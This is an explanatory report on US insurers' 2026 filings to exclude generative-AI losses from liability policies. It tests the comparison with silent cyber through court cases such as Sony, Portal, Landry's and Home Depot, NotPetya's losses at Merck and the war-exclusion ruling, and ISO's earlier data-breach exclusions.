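# Silent cyber losses as the precedent for US insurers' 2026 AI exclusions

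## What US insurers filed in 2026 and the insurance terms involved

In 2026 many US insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from the liability policies that ordinary businesses buy. On 23 April the technology news site The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS expects the approvals to matter more than most of the year's AI legislation, because a business often cannot carry on an activity it cannot insure when customers want proof of insurance before they sign.

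About twenty years ago, businesses began to claim for hacking and data breaches on ordinary property and liability policies that were written without either in mind. Insurers call this silent cyber, meaning cover for losses from cyberattacks, data breaches or computer failure that exists only because a policy does not exclude them. They responded by adding exclusions and creating a separate market for cyber insurance. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, sees the same sequence happening faster with AI, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* draws the same parallel.

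If the comparison with silent cyber is sound, an insurer that excludes AI today is avoiding an expensive mistake that insurers have made before. Otherwise, businesses could lose cover because of a faulty analogy. Judging the comparison requires knowing what the insurers filed and what a filing does.

### What a general liability policy covers

A general liability policy is the standard US business policy for claims that other people bring. For example, a small furniture maker uses an AI writing tool to draft an advertisement, and a competitor sues because one phrase is close to its slogan. (MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* has a similar case, with a five-person marketing shop.) The furniture maker sends the lawsuit to its insurer. If the policy applies, the insurer pays for the lawyers and any damages, up to a maximum called the limit. The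 promise to supply lawyers is called the "duty to defend". It matters a great deal to a small firm because, without it, the firm would have to pay for its defence even in a suit it wins.

The policy sorts claims into two parts. Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage. A claim falls here if a customer follows assembly instructions that the AI tool wrote, and the chair collapses and hurts someone. The slogan suit falls under Coverage B, which is for "personal and advertising injury", a fixed list of offences that includes defamation and some kinds of infringement in advertisements.

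Neither part, in its traditional wording, makes cover depend on the tool the business used, so an AI-written slogan is treated the same as one written by an employee. This is silent cover, which exists because a policy does not exclude a risk, though nobody meant to insure or price it. Where artificial intelligence played a part in the loss, the industry speaks of "silent AI". The opposite is affirmative cover, which a policy expressly grants for a named risk. CSIS reports that Lockton Re, a broker that arranges cover with reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers), wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks.

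A policy that is silent on AI may cover an AI-related claim, but it does not guarantee payment, and the silence makes a dispute more likely. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, summarises a September study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who spent much of 2026 reading insurers' filings. Romanosky and Robinson conclude that a policyholder whose claim would otherwise fit the policy may reasonably expect payment, but that the outcome depends on the legal theory of the lawsuit and on older exclusions written without AI in mind.

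The furniture maker's other policies cover different risks. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers claims by clients who lose money because the firm's advice or service was bad. Such a loss usually involves no injury, property damage or advertisement, so general liability does not cover it. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims against the people who run a company, for instance by investors who allege that managers exaggerated what its AI could do. Employment practices insurance covers claims by staff and job applicants who allege discrimination. Cyber insurance covers hacking and data breaches. It usually combines third-party cover, for claims that others bring, with first-party cover, for the policyholder's own losses, such as income lost while its systems are down. Businesses often buy it as a standalone policy, a separate contract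 that an insurer writes and prices for one kind of risk.

AI losses can fall under more than one of these kinds of policy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that a privacy claim over biometric technology might fall under cyber, technology E&O or general liability, and that a logistics platform's failure might fall under cyber or property insurance. Fenwick, another law firm, warns that insurers are narrowing each kind of policy independently, so a business can hold all of them and still have none that provides comprehensive cover.

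In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published a chart of how eight kinds of corporate policy treat 14 kinds of AI risk. By CSIS's count, 13 of the 112 combinations offer cover, 9 offer limited cover and 90 exclude it. CSIS's view that the chart shows insurers in retreat seems too strong. The chart came out before the new general liability exclusions took effect, and many of the gaps seem to reflect the usual division of risks between policies. Employment insurance, for example, isn't expected to pay for a patent suit. The chart lists cover for bodily injury and property damage from AI defects as available under general liability, but the broadest of the new exclusions removes that cover where generative AI is the cause.

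### How a US insurer changes its wording

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, drafts much of the standard wording in US business insurance. Insurers adopt its forms whole or adapt them, and the forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, according to the RAND study. When ISO offers a new exclusion, a large part of the market can adopt it without writing its own.

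An exclusion is policy wording that removes a stated kind of loss from cover. It can be part of the main form, but insurers usually add one by endorsement, an attached form that adds, removes or changes cover. Most of the AI exclusions are endorsements, although Fenwick points out that insurers can also reduce cover by revising main forms and tightening definitions, which customers are less likely to notice.

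ISO drafts standard endorsements and submits them to the states. It included its AI forms in a multistate filing with a proposed effective date of 1 January 2026, along with new forms on assault and human trafficking (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). An insurer that wants a form then files to adopt it in each state where it may use it, or files its own wording. State regulators review these filings, and some states must approve a form before an insurer may use it. Elsewhere, under "file-and-use" laws, the insurer can treat the form as approved if the state does not reject it within a set time, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from the trade association of independent insurance agents. The insurer must still decide whether to attach the form to a given customer's policy, normally at renewal, which comes once a year for most business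 policies.

This process applies to the admitted market, which consists of insurers that hold a state licence and generally file their forms with the state's regulator. Surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that licensed insurers turn down, mostly do not have to file, so counts of filings leave them out.

### The forms

ISO published six generative AI forms in July 2025, and insurers began filing them a month later (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Three of the forms, all optional and available from January 2026, have drawn most of the attention. The table compares them with a broader exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley. The descriptions are based on Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), which prints Verisk's summaries, and Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General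 Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

| Form | Policy it attaches to | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI (Coverages A and B) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI (Coverage B only) |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products and completed operations cover | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
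| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability | Any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, by anyone |

CG 40 47 removes the furniture maker's cover for both the slogan claim and the chair claim, while CG 40 48 removes it only for the slogan claim. CG 35 08 affects businesses that buy products and completed operations insurance separately. Contractors depend on this insurance, which covers harm that goods cause after they are sold or that work causes after the job is finished. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for the building trades, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate or design decision. The exclusion could still apply if that estimate or decision contributes to a later claim.

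ISO broadly defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video or code. Verisk based the definition on existing ones from government and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate. Software that only sorts or scores data seems to fall outside it. How broadly "arising out of" applies is a harder question for the courts to decide.

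Berkley's exclusion applies to artificial intelligence of any kind. According to the RAND study, it also excludes claims related to a company's AI training for staff, its dealings with AI vendors, its compliance with AI regulation and its public statements about AI. It would exclude claims against an executive for overselling the company's AI or for failing to disclose it. The Berkley exclusion and the ISO forms attach to different policies, although press reports tend to present Berkley's wording as a stronger version of the ISO forms. Berkley introduced its absolute exclusion for management and professional insurance, so it would not change whether the furniture maker's slogan suit is covered.

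The standard definition does not name AI agents, which are systems that act for a user, for example by placing orders or sending payments. It probably covers an agent that runs on a language model, because the definition depends on what a system can do and such an agent can create content. Some insurers do name agents. Insuraviews, a firm that collects filings from every state, has found definitions that list autonomous agents alongside language models and image generators. Its analysts also noticed that the definitions do not distinguish between a company's own AI tools and services it buys from outside. The exclusion can therefore apply to a business that has never built anything with AI if its software supplier has.

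### Who filed, and what the states did

The first insurers were publicly named in November 2025, when the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April 2026 five large insurers (AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and Berkley) had asked states to let them use the ISO forms or similar wording of their own. CSIS also names Tokio Marine, Great American and Fairfax Financial, and counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Kevin Kalinich of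 the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The industry calls this accumulation, the build-up of losses across many policies from a single cause.

Insuraviews examined over 40,000 forms of all kinds that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. About 38% were exclusions, twice the number of extensions of cover. Seven insurers filed more than 60% of the generative AI exclusions. Liberty Mutual and AXA, which are not among the eight companies that CSIS names, together filed almost 28% of them. The Insuraviews analysts took this concentration, and the similarity of the wording to ISO's, as a sign that insurers were following ISO's lead rather than each devising its own response.

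About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in that sample were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the limit of the policy beneath. Suppose the furniture maker has general liability insurance with a limit of $1 million and an umbrella policy for the next $5 million, and a customer wins $3 million over the collapsed chair. If only the umbrella policy has the AI exclusion, the general liability insurer pays its $1 million and the furniture maker owes the other $2 million. A business that checked only its main policy would find no mention of AI and could conclude that its coverage hadn't changed.

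In the longest count, Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Supporting filings peaked at 413 in February 2026. Nearly all the records (3,955) involved policies that contractors and small businesses commonly carry, so the exclusions matter beyond technology companies.

Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS, which draws on The Information's report. This ranking counts approvals, so states that receive many filings will tend to rank higher. The Information put the approval rate above 80%. Insuraviews, whose data stop two days before The Information published, put it at just over 41%, with outright disapprovals below 1%. The gap probably comes from filings that states had not yet ruled on. In Insuraviews's data, well over half the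 filings were neither approved nor disapproved, and more than 97% of those with a decision were approved. The Information also looked at a narrower group, subsidiaries of large insurers. Refusals were rare on either figure, and the Insuraviews analysts thought they were rarer than is usual for a new kind of exclusion. The analysts believed regulators were treating the forms as standard risk management.

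State regulators did refuse some AI exclusions. Big "I" doesn't name the states, but it relays the reasons Insuraviews found: language that was too broad, a missing or inadequate definition of generative AI, wording that removed the insurer's duty to defend, and conflict with new state AI laws. The first three are drafting problems, which an insurer can fix before filing again. Only the conflict with state law suggests that a regulator might object to an AI exclusion however well it is drafted.

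### How many policies carry the exclusions

Insurers do not have to use a form once it is approved. CSIS reports that AIG now has regulatory permission to apply its exclusion but has said it has no current plans to do so. Big "I" describes such a form as a "back-pocket tool." It says insurers file early to start the state's review period or to prepare for a risk they cannot yet assess, and may later attach the form only to customers who look risky.

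Of Trades Coverage's 4,078 records, 2,369 were already in force by the end of July, meaning the insurer could use the form in that state. The records do not show how many policies carry an exclusion. One record might stand for an exclusion on every policy an insurer sells in Florida, or on none. The records therefore do not support the headline of Rosanes's September article, which described the 2,369 records as "thousands of CGL policies" (CGL is commercial general liability).

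In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, had predicted before the launch that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells insurance for the losses that the exclusions remove, so he had a financial interest in their adoption. The RAND study, published in September, had no data on adoption either. Romanosky and Robinson concluded that the largest group of insurers neither excludes AI nor expressly covers it, but they inferred this by elimination, based on which insurers had filed in the admitted market.

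The evidence from autumn 2026 is more opinion than measurement. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, was still saying that a broad exclusion "could" create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In November, Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, said that most companies had lost AI protection they assumed they had, often without notice. She may be right, but the figure beside her remark in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) is the same 2,369 filing records, and she cautioned in the same interview that "just because it's filed doesn't mean that it's been implemented."

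Filing counts can also understate insurers' retreat from AI coverage. They leave out surplus lines insurers, some of which were using AI exclusions before the ISO forms arrived, according to Big “I”. They also leave out sublimits, which keep AI inside a cyber or E&O policy but cap the payout for AI losses at a small fraction of the policy's limit. CSIS treats these caps as the second half of the retreat.

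Competition will affect how far the exclusions spread. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects rapid adoption of some version of an AI exclusion in most kinds of policy. She also thought insurers had reason to hold back, because a policy without AI cover is harder to sell to customers who use AI in everything they do, and a rival may prefer to cover the risk and charge extra. McMullin expected the first court fights to be over D&O and E&O policies, which have the broadest exclusions. As of July, no leading case had tested any of the wording.

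## What cyber losses cost policies that had not priced them

US courts have been ruling on cyber claims under ordinary business policies since at least 2013. Some claims came from companies whose customers sued them over stolen data, and who asked their general liability insurers to defend them. These suits led to conflicting rulings. Other claims came from companies that lost the use of their own computers and claimed on their property insurance. These property claims account for most of the measured cost, and nearly all of that came from one attack, NotPetya, in June 2017.

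### Data breaches under general liability policies

If a hacker copies customers' card numbers from the furniture maker's server and the customers sue, Coverage A is little help, because nobody was injured and a copied file is hard to describe as damaged property. Coverage B looks more promising, because its list of offences includes publication, "in any manner", of material that violates a person's right of privacy. That wording suits a magazine article or an advertisement better than a data breach, but it doesn't rule a breach out. Policyholders therefore argued that a breach was a publication, and insurers argued that it wasn't, or that someone other than the policyholder had published the material.

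The best-known dispute began in April 2011, when hackers broke into Sony's PlayStation network and took the personal information of tens of millions of users. More than 50 class actions followed, and estimates of Sony's losses ran as high as $2 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2014). Zurich American, one of Sony's general liability insurers, asked a New York court to rule that it did not have to defend Sony or pay damages. In February 2014 Justice Jeffrey Oing ruled for Zurich. He accepted that the break-in amounted to publication of the information, but held that the policy covered only publication by the policyholder, not by hackers.

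Sony had relied on the words "in any manner", but the court took them to describe how the material was spread, not who spread it, according to *PlayStation Problems* (2014), an alert from the law firm Cozen O'Connor. Zurich had also argued that every offence on the Coverage B list required a deliberate act by the policyholder. Sony replied that if Zurich had wanted to limit the cover to Sony's own acts, it should have said so in the policy. Sony appealed, but the companies settled in April 2015 before the appeal court ruled (Insurance Journal, 2015).

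Six months after the Sony decision, a federal court ruled for a policyholder on rather different facts. Portal Healthcare Solutions stored medical records for hospitals. Two patients searched for their own names on Google and found that the first result linked to their records, which anyone could have read or downloaded for more than four months. Portal's insurer, Travelers, argued that Portal had not published the records because its whole business was keeping them private, and because nobody except the patients was known to have looked at them. In *The Travelers Indemnity Company of America v. Portal Healthcare Solutions, LLC* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected both arguments. It reasoned that publishing something means placing it before the public, whether or not anyone meant to do so or anyone reads it. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals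 court for the region, agreed in April 2016 that Travelers had to defend Portal, according to Simpson Thacher's *Fourth Circuit Rules That Insurer Must Defend Class Action Suit* (2016).

The two decisions can be reconciled, because Portal exposed the records itself while outsiders broke into Sony's network. The Fifth Circuit did not draw that distinction in a later Texas case, *Landry's, Incorporated v. The Insurance Company of the State of Pennsylvania* (2021). Landry's, which runs restaurants, hotels and casinos, found that someone had installed a program on its payment devices. The program had collected details from millions of credit cards over about a year and a half. Visa and Mastercard charged the company's payment processor about $20 million for the resulting losses, and the processor sued Landry's to recover the money. A lower court found no publication, because a third party had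 stolen the data. The Fifth Circuit reversed, holding that "in any manner" called for the broadest meaning of publication, which includes exposing information to view. On the processor's allegations, Landry's had exposed the card data to the hackers, and the hackers had exposed it again by using it to buy things, either of which counted as publication.

Oing and the Fifth Circuit drew opposite conclusions from the same three words. Both rulings can stand because state law governs insurance contracts, and the courts were applying different states' laws. Other courts were divided too. In 2013, a federal court in California had ruled for a policyholder in a case over the hospital records of some 20,000 patients. Halloran Sage's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Duty to Defend Cyber Claim Under CGL Policy* (2016) pointed out that the Portal decision conflicted with at least two state rulings, one of them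 from the Connecticut Supreme Court.

Insurers did much better when their policies excluded data losses. Hackers stole the card details of tens of millions of Home Depot customers in 2014, and the retailer settled with financial institutions for about $170 million. Its cyber insurers paid up to $100 million, and Home Depot asked its general liability insurers to contribute to the rest, according to Justia's *Home Depot, Inc. v. Steadfast Insurance Co* (2025). The liability policies excluded damages arising from the loss of electronic data, the loss of its use, or the inability to access it, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Home Depot, Inc., et al. v. Steadfast Ins. Co., et al* (2025). The court found the exclusion unambiguous and ruled that the insurers owed neither a defence nor payment, as Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit Affirms That Liability Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2025) reports.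 In Law360's *Home Depot Ruling Tolls Death Knell For 'Silent Cyber'* (2025), lawyers at Zelle, a firm that had represented insurers against Merck, described the decision as another step towards the end of silent cyber coverage.

These cases are better evidence of uncertainty about coverage than of cost, because none of them fixed an amount that a general liability insurer had to pay for a breach. The Portal and Landry's rulings concerned only the duty to defend, which is easier for a policyholder to establish than a right to have damages paid. In Virginia, for example, an insurer must defend a suit if the complaint describes something that the policy even arguably covers, but it may not have to pay the damages. Defence costs in a class action can be large, though, and insurers may also have paid or settled breach claims without a court ruling. Robert Cattanach, a lawyer at Dorsey & Whitney,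 told Insurance Journal that before the Sony ruling insurers had probably been afraid to litigate the issue in case they lost. The lack of cost evidence matters for the comparison with AI because the ISO exclusions attach to general liability policies, where the cost of silent cyber is hardest to establish.

### How NotPetya spread

The property losses are much better documented. The American drugmaker Merck was the attack's largest known victim, and the fullest account of the attack on it is in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division's ruling on its insurance claim.

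Merck, like many companies that do business in Ukraine, used an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send invoices and tax data to the Ukrainian government. Some time before 14 April 2017, attackers gained access to the program's source code and to its maker's system for distributing updates. They added a backdoor, or hidden way in, to the updates. A Merck server in Ukraine checked for new versions automatically and received the altered software. The attackers could then send instructions to the computers of M.E.Doc's customers and collect information about their networks, disguising the traffic as routine checks for updates.

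On 27 June the NotPetya malware began encrypting the data on each machine it reached, leaving the machine unusable. It also displayed a ransom demand for a key to recover the files, and victims paid thousands of dollars within hours. Most could not recover their data. Once inside a company's network, the malware spread without further use of M.E.Doc. It infected about 10,000 Merck machines in 90 seconds, 20,000 in five minutes and eventually more than 40,000. Merck said the attack shut down production facilities and disrupted its research and sales.

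NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil company Rosneft. The White House later blamed the Russian government and called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history", according to K&L Gates (2023). The Kremlin denied involvement. The US Department of Homeland Security put the total damage at $10 billion (cited in Garrie and Rosen, 2019).

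The attack's victims mainly suffered losses of their own, from ruined machines and from sales and production that stopped while the machines were down. They did not face a wave of privacy suits like those against Sony. Large companies usually insure lost sales and production, called business interruption, under their property insurance, which was written mainly for fires and storms. Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover any cause of loss or damage that they do not exclude. Together they would pay up to $1.75 billion, once Merck had borne the first $150 million.

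Merck's claim does not quite fit the label "silent cyber", though the industry treats it as the leading example. Merck's policies defined physical damage to include the destruction or corruption of computer data and software. A separate clause covered losses from computer equipment that failed because of a malicious act against Merck. The law firm Reed Smith notes that neither side disputed the cover for damaged data. The insurers had therefore agreed in writing to insure some cyber damage. They probably had not priced the risk of malware disabling tens of thousands of machines on several continents, at many insured companies on the same day.

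### The $3 billion estimate

The NotPetya loss figures people quote come from Property Claim Services (PCS), which has estimated insurers' catastrophe losses for decades and, like ISO, belongs to Verisk. *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber* (Evans, 2018) reported that in November 2018 PCS put the insured loss at more than $3 billion worldwide, about 90% of it silent. Merck accounted for $1.75 billion of silent loss and $250 million of affirmative loss. Three other companies, each with a loss above $100 million, accounted for about $1 billion more. Artemis' later *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* put the total at just under $3.3 billion, still about 90% silent.

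These figures imply that insurance written specifically for cyber paid only about $50 million worldwide to victims other than Merck. Ten per cent of $3 billion is $300 million, and Merck's affirmative cover accounted for $250 million of that.

PCS seems to use "silent" to mean losses on policies other than cyber policies, regardless of what coverage those policies offered for computer damage. Most of the silent losses were for business interruption under property insurance. PCS also found small losses under errors and omissions policies and under kidnap and ransom policies, which some companies could claim on because the malware had demanded money.

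The total is a forecast that PCS built from a survey, using the method described in Verisk's *PCS Global Cyber*. When PCS expects a cyber event to cost insurers at least $250 million, it asks insurers and reinsurers which of their customers were affected, how much they expect each large claim to cost them in the end, and what they think the whole industry will lose. PCS combines the answers into one estimate, then repeats the survey every quarter until the estimate is stable and no major lawsuit could change it. Once PCS closes an event, it has the supporting documents destroyed and keeps only the industry totals, so outsiders can't compare the estimate with what insurers eventually paid.

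In Merck's case, the estimated loss could be much larger than the claims paid. Most of its property insurers had formally refused its claim in August 2018, three months before the estimate passed $3 billion, so the $1.75 billion included money that insurers were disputing in court. The amount is also exactly the limit of Merck's property policies. In court, Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion. If they were close to that figure, the property insurers would have owed about $1.25 billion at most, after the $150 million that Merck had to bear itself. PCS may have learned of further losses, or the insurers may have told it to expect the worst. Either way, the total is a reasonable guide to the scale of the losses that insurers feared, but it does not measure claims paid.

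### The war exclusion in court

Merck's insurers had no cyber exclusion they could use against the claim. The policies excluded twenty specific causes of loss. The only exclusion the data clause named concerned how computers recognise dates and did not apply to malware. The insurers relied instead on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Similar wording had been in property policies since the 1950s.

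Merck reported its loss in July 2017, and in March 2018 most of the insurers warned that the exclusion might apply. Merck sued in August 2018, and most of the insurers denied the claim later that month. Kroll, a firm they had hired to investigate, had concluded that people working for Russia were "very likely" behind the attack.

The insurers' case rested on the word "hostile", which they argued has its ordinary dictionary meaning of unfriendly or intending harm, so that the exclusion covers any harmful act by a government. Liberatore (2023), in *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel*, reports both sides' arguments to the appeal judges. James Rocap, for AIG, described Merck's losses as "collateral damage" from a Russian attack on Ukraine. Laura Foggan, for an insurers' trade association, argued that nobody could expect insurers to list every act that a general exclusion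 covers. She warned that if courts demanded such a list, other broad exclusions would become doubtful whenever something new happened. Mark Mosier, for Merck, answered that war means armed force and that dictionaries define cyberwar separately. He added that even if a cyberattack could be an act of war, putting malware into accounting software was not one. Judge Heidi Currier asked how the attack could be warlike when more than 80% of Merck's losses were in the United States.

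The trial judge had already ruled for Merck in December 2021, partly because the insurers had kept virtually the same exclusion for years, even though both sides knew that cyberattacks, including attacks by governments, had become more common. The insurers could have changed the wording to tell Merck that the exclusion applied to such attacks. Because they hadn't, Merck was entitled to assume that it meant traditional warfare. A group of insurance law professors made a similar point on appeal, arguing that the insurers could have used readily available wording to exclude or limit cyber losses but hadn't.

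The New Jersey Appellate Division upheld the decision on 1 May 2023. It reasoned that once a loss falls within a policy's general terms, the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and that courts must read exclusions narrowly. Reading this exclusion narrowly, the court found that it required some military action and that a government's ill will was not enough.

The Appellate Division then compared NotPetya with earlier cases about war. During the Vietnam War, a parachute flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it down, and a court held that a war exclusion applied because an aircraft had dropped the flare as part of military operations. In an older case, two merchant ships in a wartime convoy collided through bad navigation. They were in the convoy only because of the war, but the court held that the collision was not a war loss. The Appellate Division thought NotPetya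 was more like the collision. The attackers had gone after a civilian software company, and its civilian customers suffered the damage.

That was enough to decide the case, so the court did not have to determine whether Russia was responsible. Shniderman's *Prove It! Judging the Hostile-or-Warlike-Action Exclusion in Cyber-Insurance Policies* had identified attribution as one obstacle for insurers, which must prove both who carried out an attack and what kind of act it was. The court also declined to list the cyberattacks that the exclusion might cover. A court could reach a different result for an attack on a military target or one that supported an armed operation.

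By the time of the appeal, many of the insurers had settled. The remaining eight were disputing about $699 million, just under 40% of Merck's $1.75 billion in property cover. They took the case to the New Jersey Supreme Court but settled in January 2024, a few days before the hearing, so the court never ruled on the exclusion. McGuireWoods, a law firm, wrote that month that the parties had not disclosed the terms or the amount. The public doesn't know how much of the $1.75 billion the insurers paid.

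The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich. NotPetya hit Mondelez twice and left 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops "permanently dysfunctional", according to court papers quoted in The Irish Times. Mondelez's property policy expressly covered damage to data and software from malicious code. Zurich at first handled the claim in the usual way and promised an initial payment of $10 million, Intelligent Insurer reported. Zurich rejected the entire claim eleven months after Mondelez filed it, citing a war exclusion much like the one in Merck's policy. Mondelez sued in Illinois in October 2018 for about $100 million, and the companies settled in late 2022 without a ruling.

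Most NotPetya claims seem to have caused less trouble. Nick Insua, a lawyer at Reed Smith, said insurers "routinely" covered smaller ones, according to United Policyholders' *Merck's $1.4 billion cyberattack claim*. Insua had worked on a brief supporting Merck, so he had an interest in presenting the refusals as exceptional. But Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, which PCS published in July 2019, also described the handling of losses until then as "fairly smooth". Insurers seem to have used the war exclusion mainly against the largest claims.

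In the Merck case, the judges refused to stretch an old war exclusion to cover something it did not mention. The decision does not mean that courts will make insurers pay for new technological risks whatever their policies exclude, though it is sometimes read that way. In the Home Depot case, a court enforced an exclusion that clearly dealt with data.

### How concentrated the loss was

Insurers had paid very little for large cyberattacks before NotPetya. PCS found a dozen cyber events over a 20-year period that each caused at least $500 million of economic damage. It estimates that the Mydoom worm of 2004 cost the world economy $38 billion and NotPetya $10 billion. Yet only NotPetya and WannaCry, another 2017 attack, caused direct losses large enough for the global insurance industry to notice. WannaCry did about $4 billion of economic damage but cost insurers only $50–60 million. Verisk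 attributes the small figure to waiting periods, clauses that exclude the first hours of an interruption. NotPetya, by contrast, disrupted large companies whose property insurance included a great deal of business interruption cover.

NotPetya's losses were concentrated in a handful of companies. Merck accounted for about $2 billion of the first $3 billion, and the next three companies for almost all the rest. In the 2019 paper, PCS calculated that two companies' losses made up more than 80% of the insured total. PCS also warned that the industry's loss could rise by more than 30% if FedEx's economic loss of about $1 billion became an insured one. Shareholders had just sued FedEx over the damage to its subsidiary TNT Express.

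Some of this concentration may come from how PCS counts losses. It records silent losses only when an event affects more than one insurer and more than one policyholder, and is likely to cost at least $250 million. For losses at single companies, it tracks only affirmative cover. For example, it left out the 2017 computer failures at Delta and British Airways because the airlines were trying to recover their losses under property and general liability policies. A full count of silent cyber would include such claims. Smaller silent losses may therefore have added up to a significant sum over the years without appearing in any industry total.

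The losses PCS did measure depended heavily on which companies the malware happened to reach. Verisk wrote that without the two largest losses, NotPetya would have cost insurers about as much as "a particularly nasty single-state hailstorm".

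## How insurers excluded cyber and built a separate market

Insurers began removing cyber losses from general liability policies sixteen years before NotPetya. They did it in stages, with ISO ruling out one argument for cover each time and leaving others open. Property insurers acted later, and those in London did so because their regulator and their market's managers required them to.

### Liability exclusions from 2001 to 2023

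Coverage A of a general liability policy pays for damage to "tangible property" and for the loss of use of tangible property that isn't damaged. Suppose one of the furniture maker's installers trips over a cable in a customer's office and wipes the customer's sales records. The records are hard to describe as tangible, but the computer is, and the customer may not be able to work on it until someone restores the records. Bodden (2005), in *Tangible Cash for an Intangible Loss*, found that courts tended to refuse cover for lost data itself, but that some policyholders had won by claiming for hardware that the data loss had made unusable.

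ISO's 2001 policy form excluded electronic records from the definition of property damage. *Section 10.7 Property Damage Liability* (2015) reprints the sentence ISO added: "For the purposes of this insurance, electronic data is not tangible property." On paper, a policyholder could still claim for a computer that had become useless.

ISO began filing its next revision in March 2004, for policies starting on or after 1 December that year, according to IRMI's *The 2004 ISO CGL Policy*. The revised form excluded damages arising out of the loss or corruption of electronic data, or the inability to use it. *Risk Management*, an article in the insurance trade magazine Rough Notes, treats this as a restatement of what ISO had meant in 2001. The exclusion looks wider than that, because damages "arising out of" lost data could include the loss of use of the computer as well as the loss of the records.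 Home Depot's claim failed in 2025 because of similar wording.

At the same time, ISO gave insurers two ways to restore some of the cover. One was an endorsement that covered lost data if the loss followed physical damage, such as an installer dropping the customer's server. The other was a separate policy form, CG 00 65, which covers liability for lost data even without physical damage, according to Rough Notes. The furniture maker could therefore still insure against wiping a customer's records, but it had to know about the gap and ask for the cover.

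The version of the data exclusion printed in *Cover for Cyber and Data* does not apply to claims for bodily injury, although insurers can attach an endorsement that deletes this exception. The article gives the example of an electrician in a medical office who damages the data in a computer that controls a piece of equipment, and a patient is hurt. The electrician is covered for the patient's claim unless an endorsement has deleted the exception.

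None of this touched Coverage B, where Sony and Portal later looked for cover after their data breaches. ISO turned to Coverage B in 2013 with an optional endorsement that deleted the privacy offence from the list altogether. It followed with three more endorsements, available in many states from 1 May 2014, which Ron Beiderman of ISO described to Insurance Journal that July:

- CG 21 06 excludes injury or damage arising out of access to or disclosure of confidential or personal information, under both Coverage A and Coverage B. It keeps cover for people who suffer bodily injury because of lost or corrupted data.
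- CG 21 07 is almost the same but has no exception for bodily injury.
- CG 21 08 removes only the Coverage B part.

If a hacker steals card numbers from the furniture maker and its customers sue, CG 21 06 removes the cover that Portal won in court. Beiderman explained that it also excludes the usual costs of a breach, including notifying customers, monitoring their credit and hiring investigators. ISO structured its generative AI forms similarly eleven years later, with CG 40 47 applying to both coverages and CG 40 48 only to Coverage B.

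The 2014 forms also resemble the AI forms in that little was known about their use. By mid-June 2014 insurers could use them in 53 of 54 US jurisdictions, all except Maryland. Beiderman said ISO could not be certain whether or how insurers were using them, because it does not require anyone to adopt its forms. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *Standard CGL Policy Form Adds Data Breach Coverage Exclusion*, wrote that ISO "requires" the endorsement, which contradicts ISO's account. Disputes also continued over policies without the exclusion. The Fifth Circuit's 2021 ruling for Landry's relied on the old words "in any manner".

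When Insurance Journal asked Beiderman whether the industry had been slow, he disagreed and said ISO tried not to change its forms until an issue had developed enough for it to tailor the response. ISO seems to have given that consideration less weight with AI.

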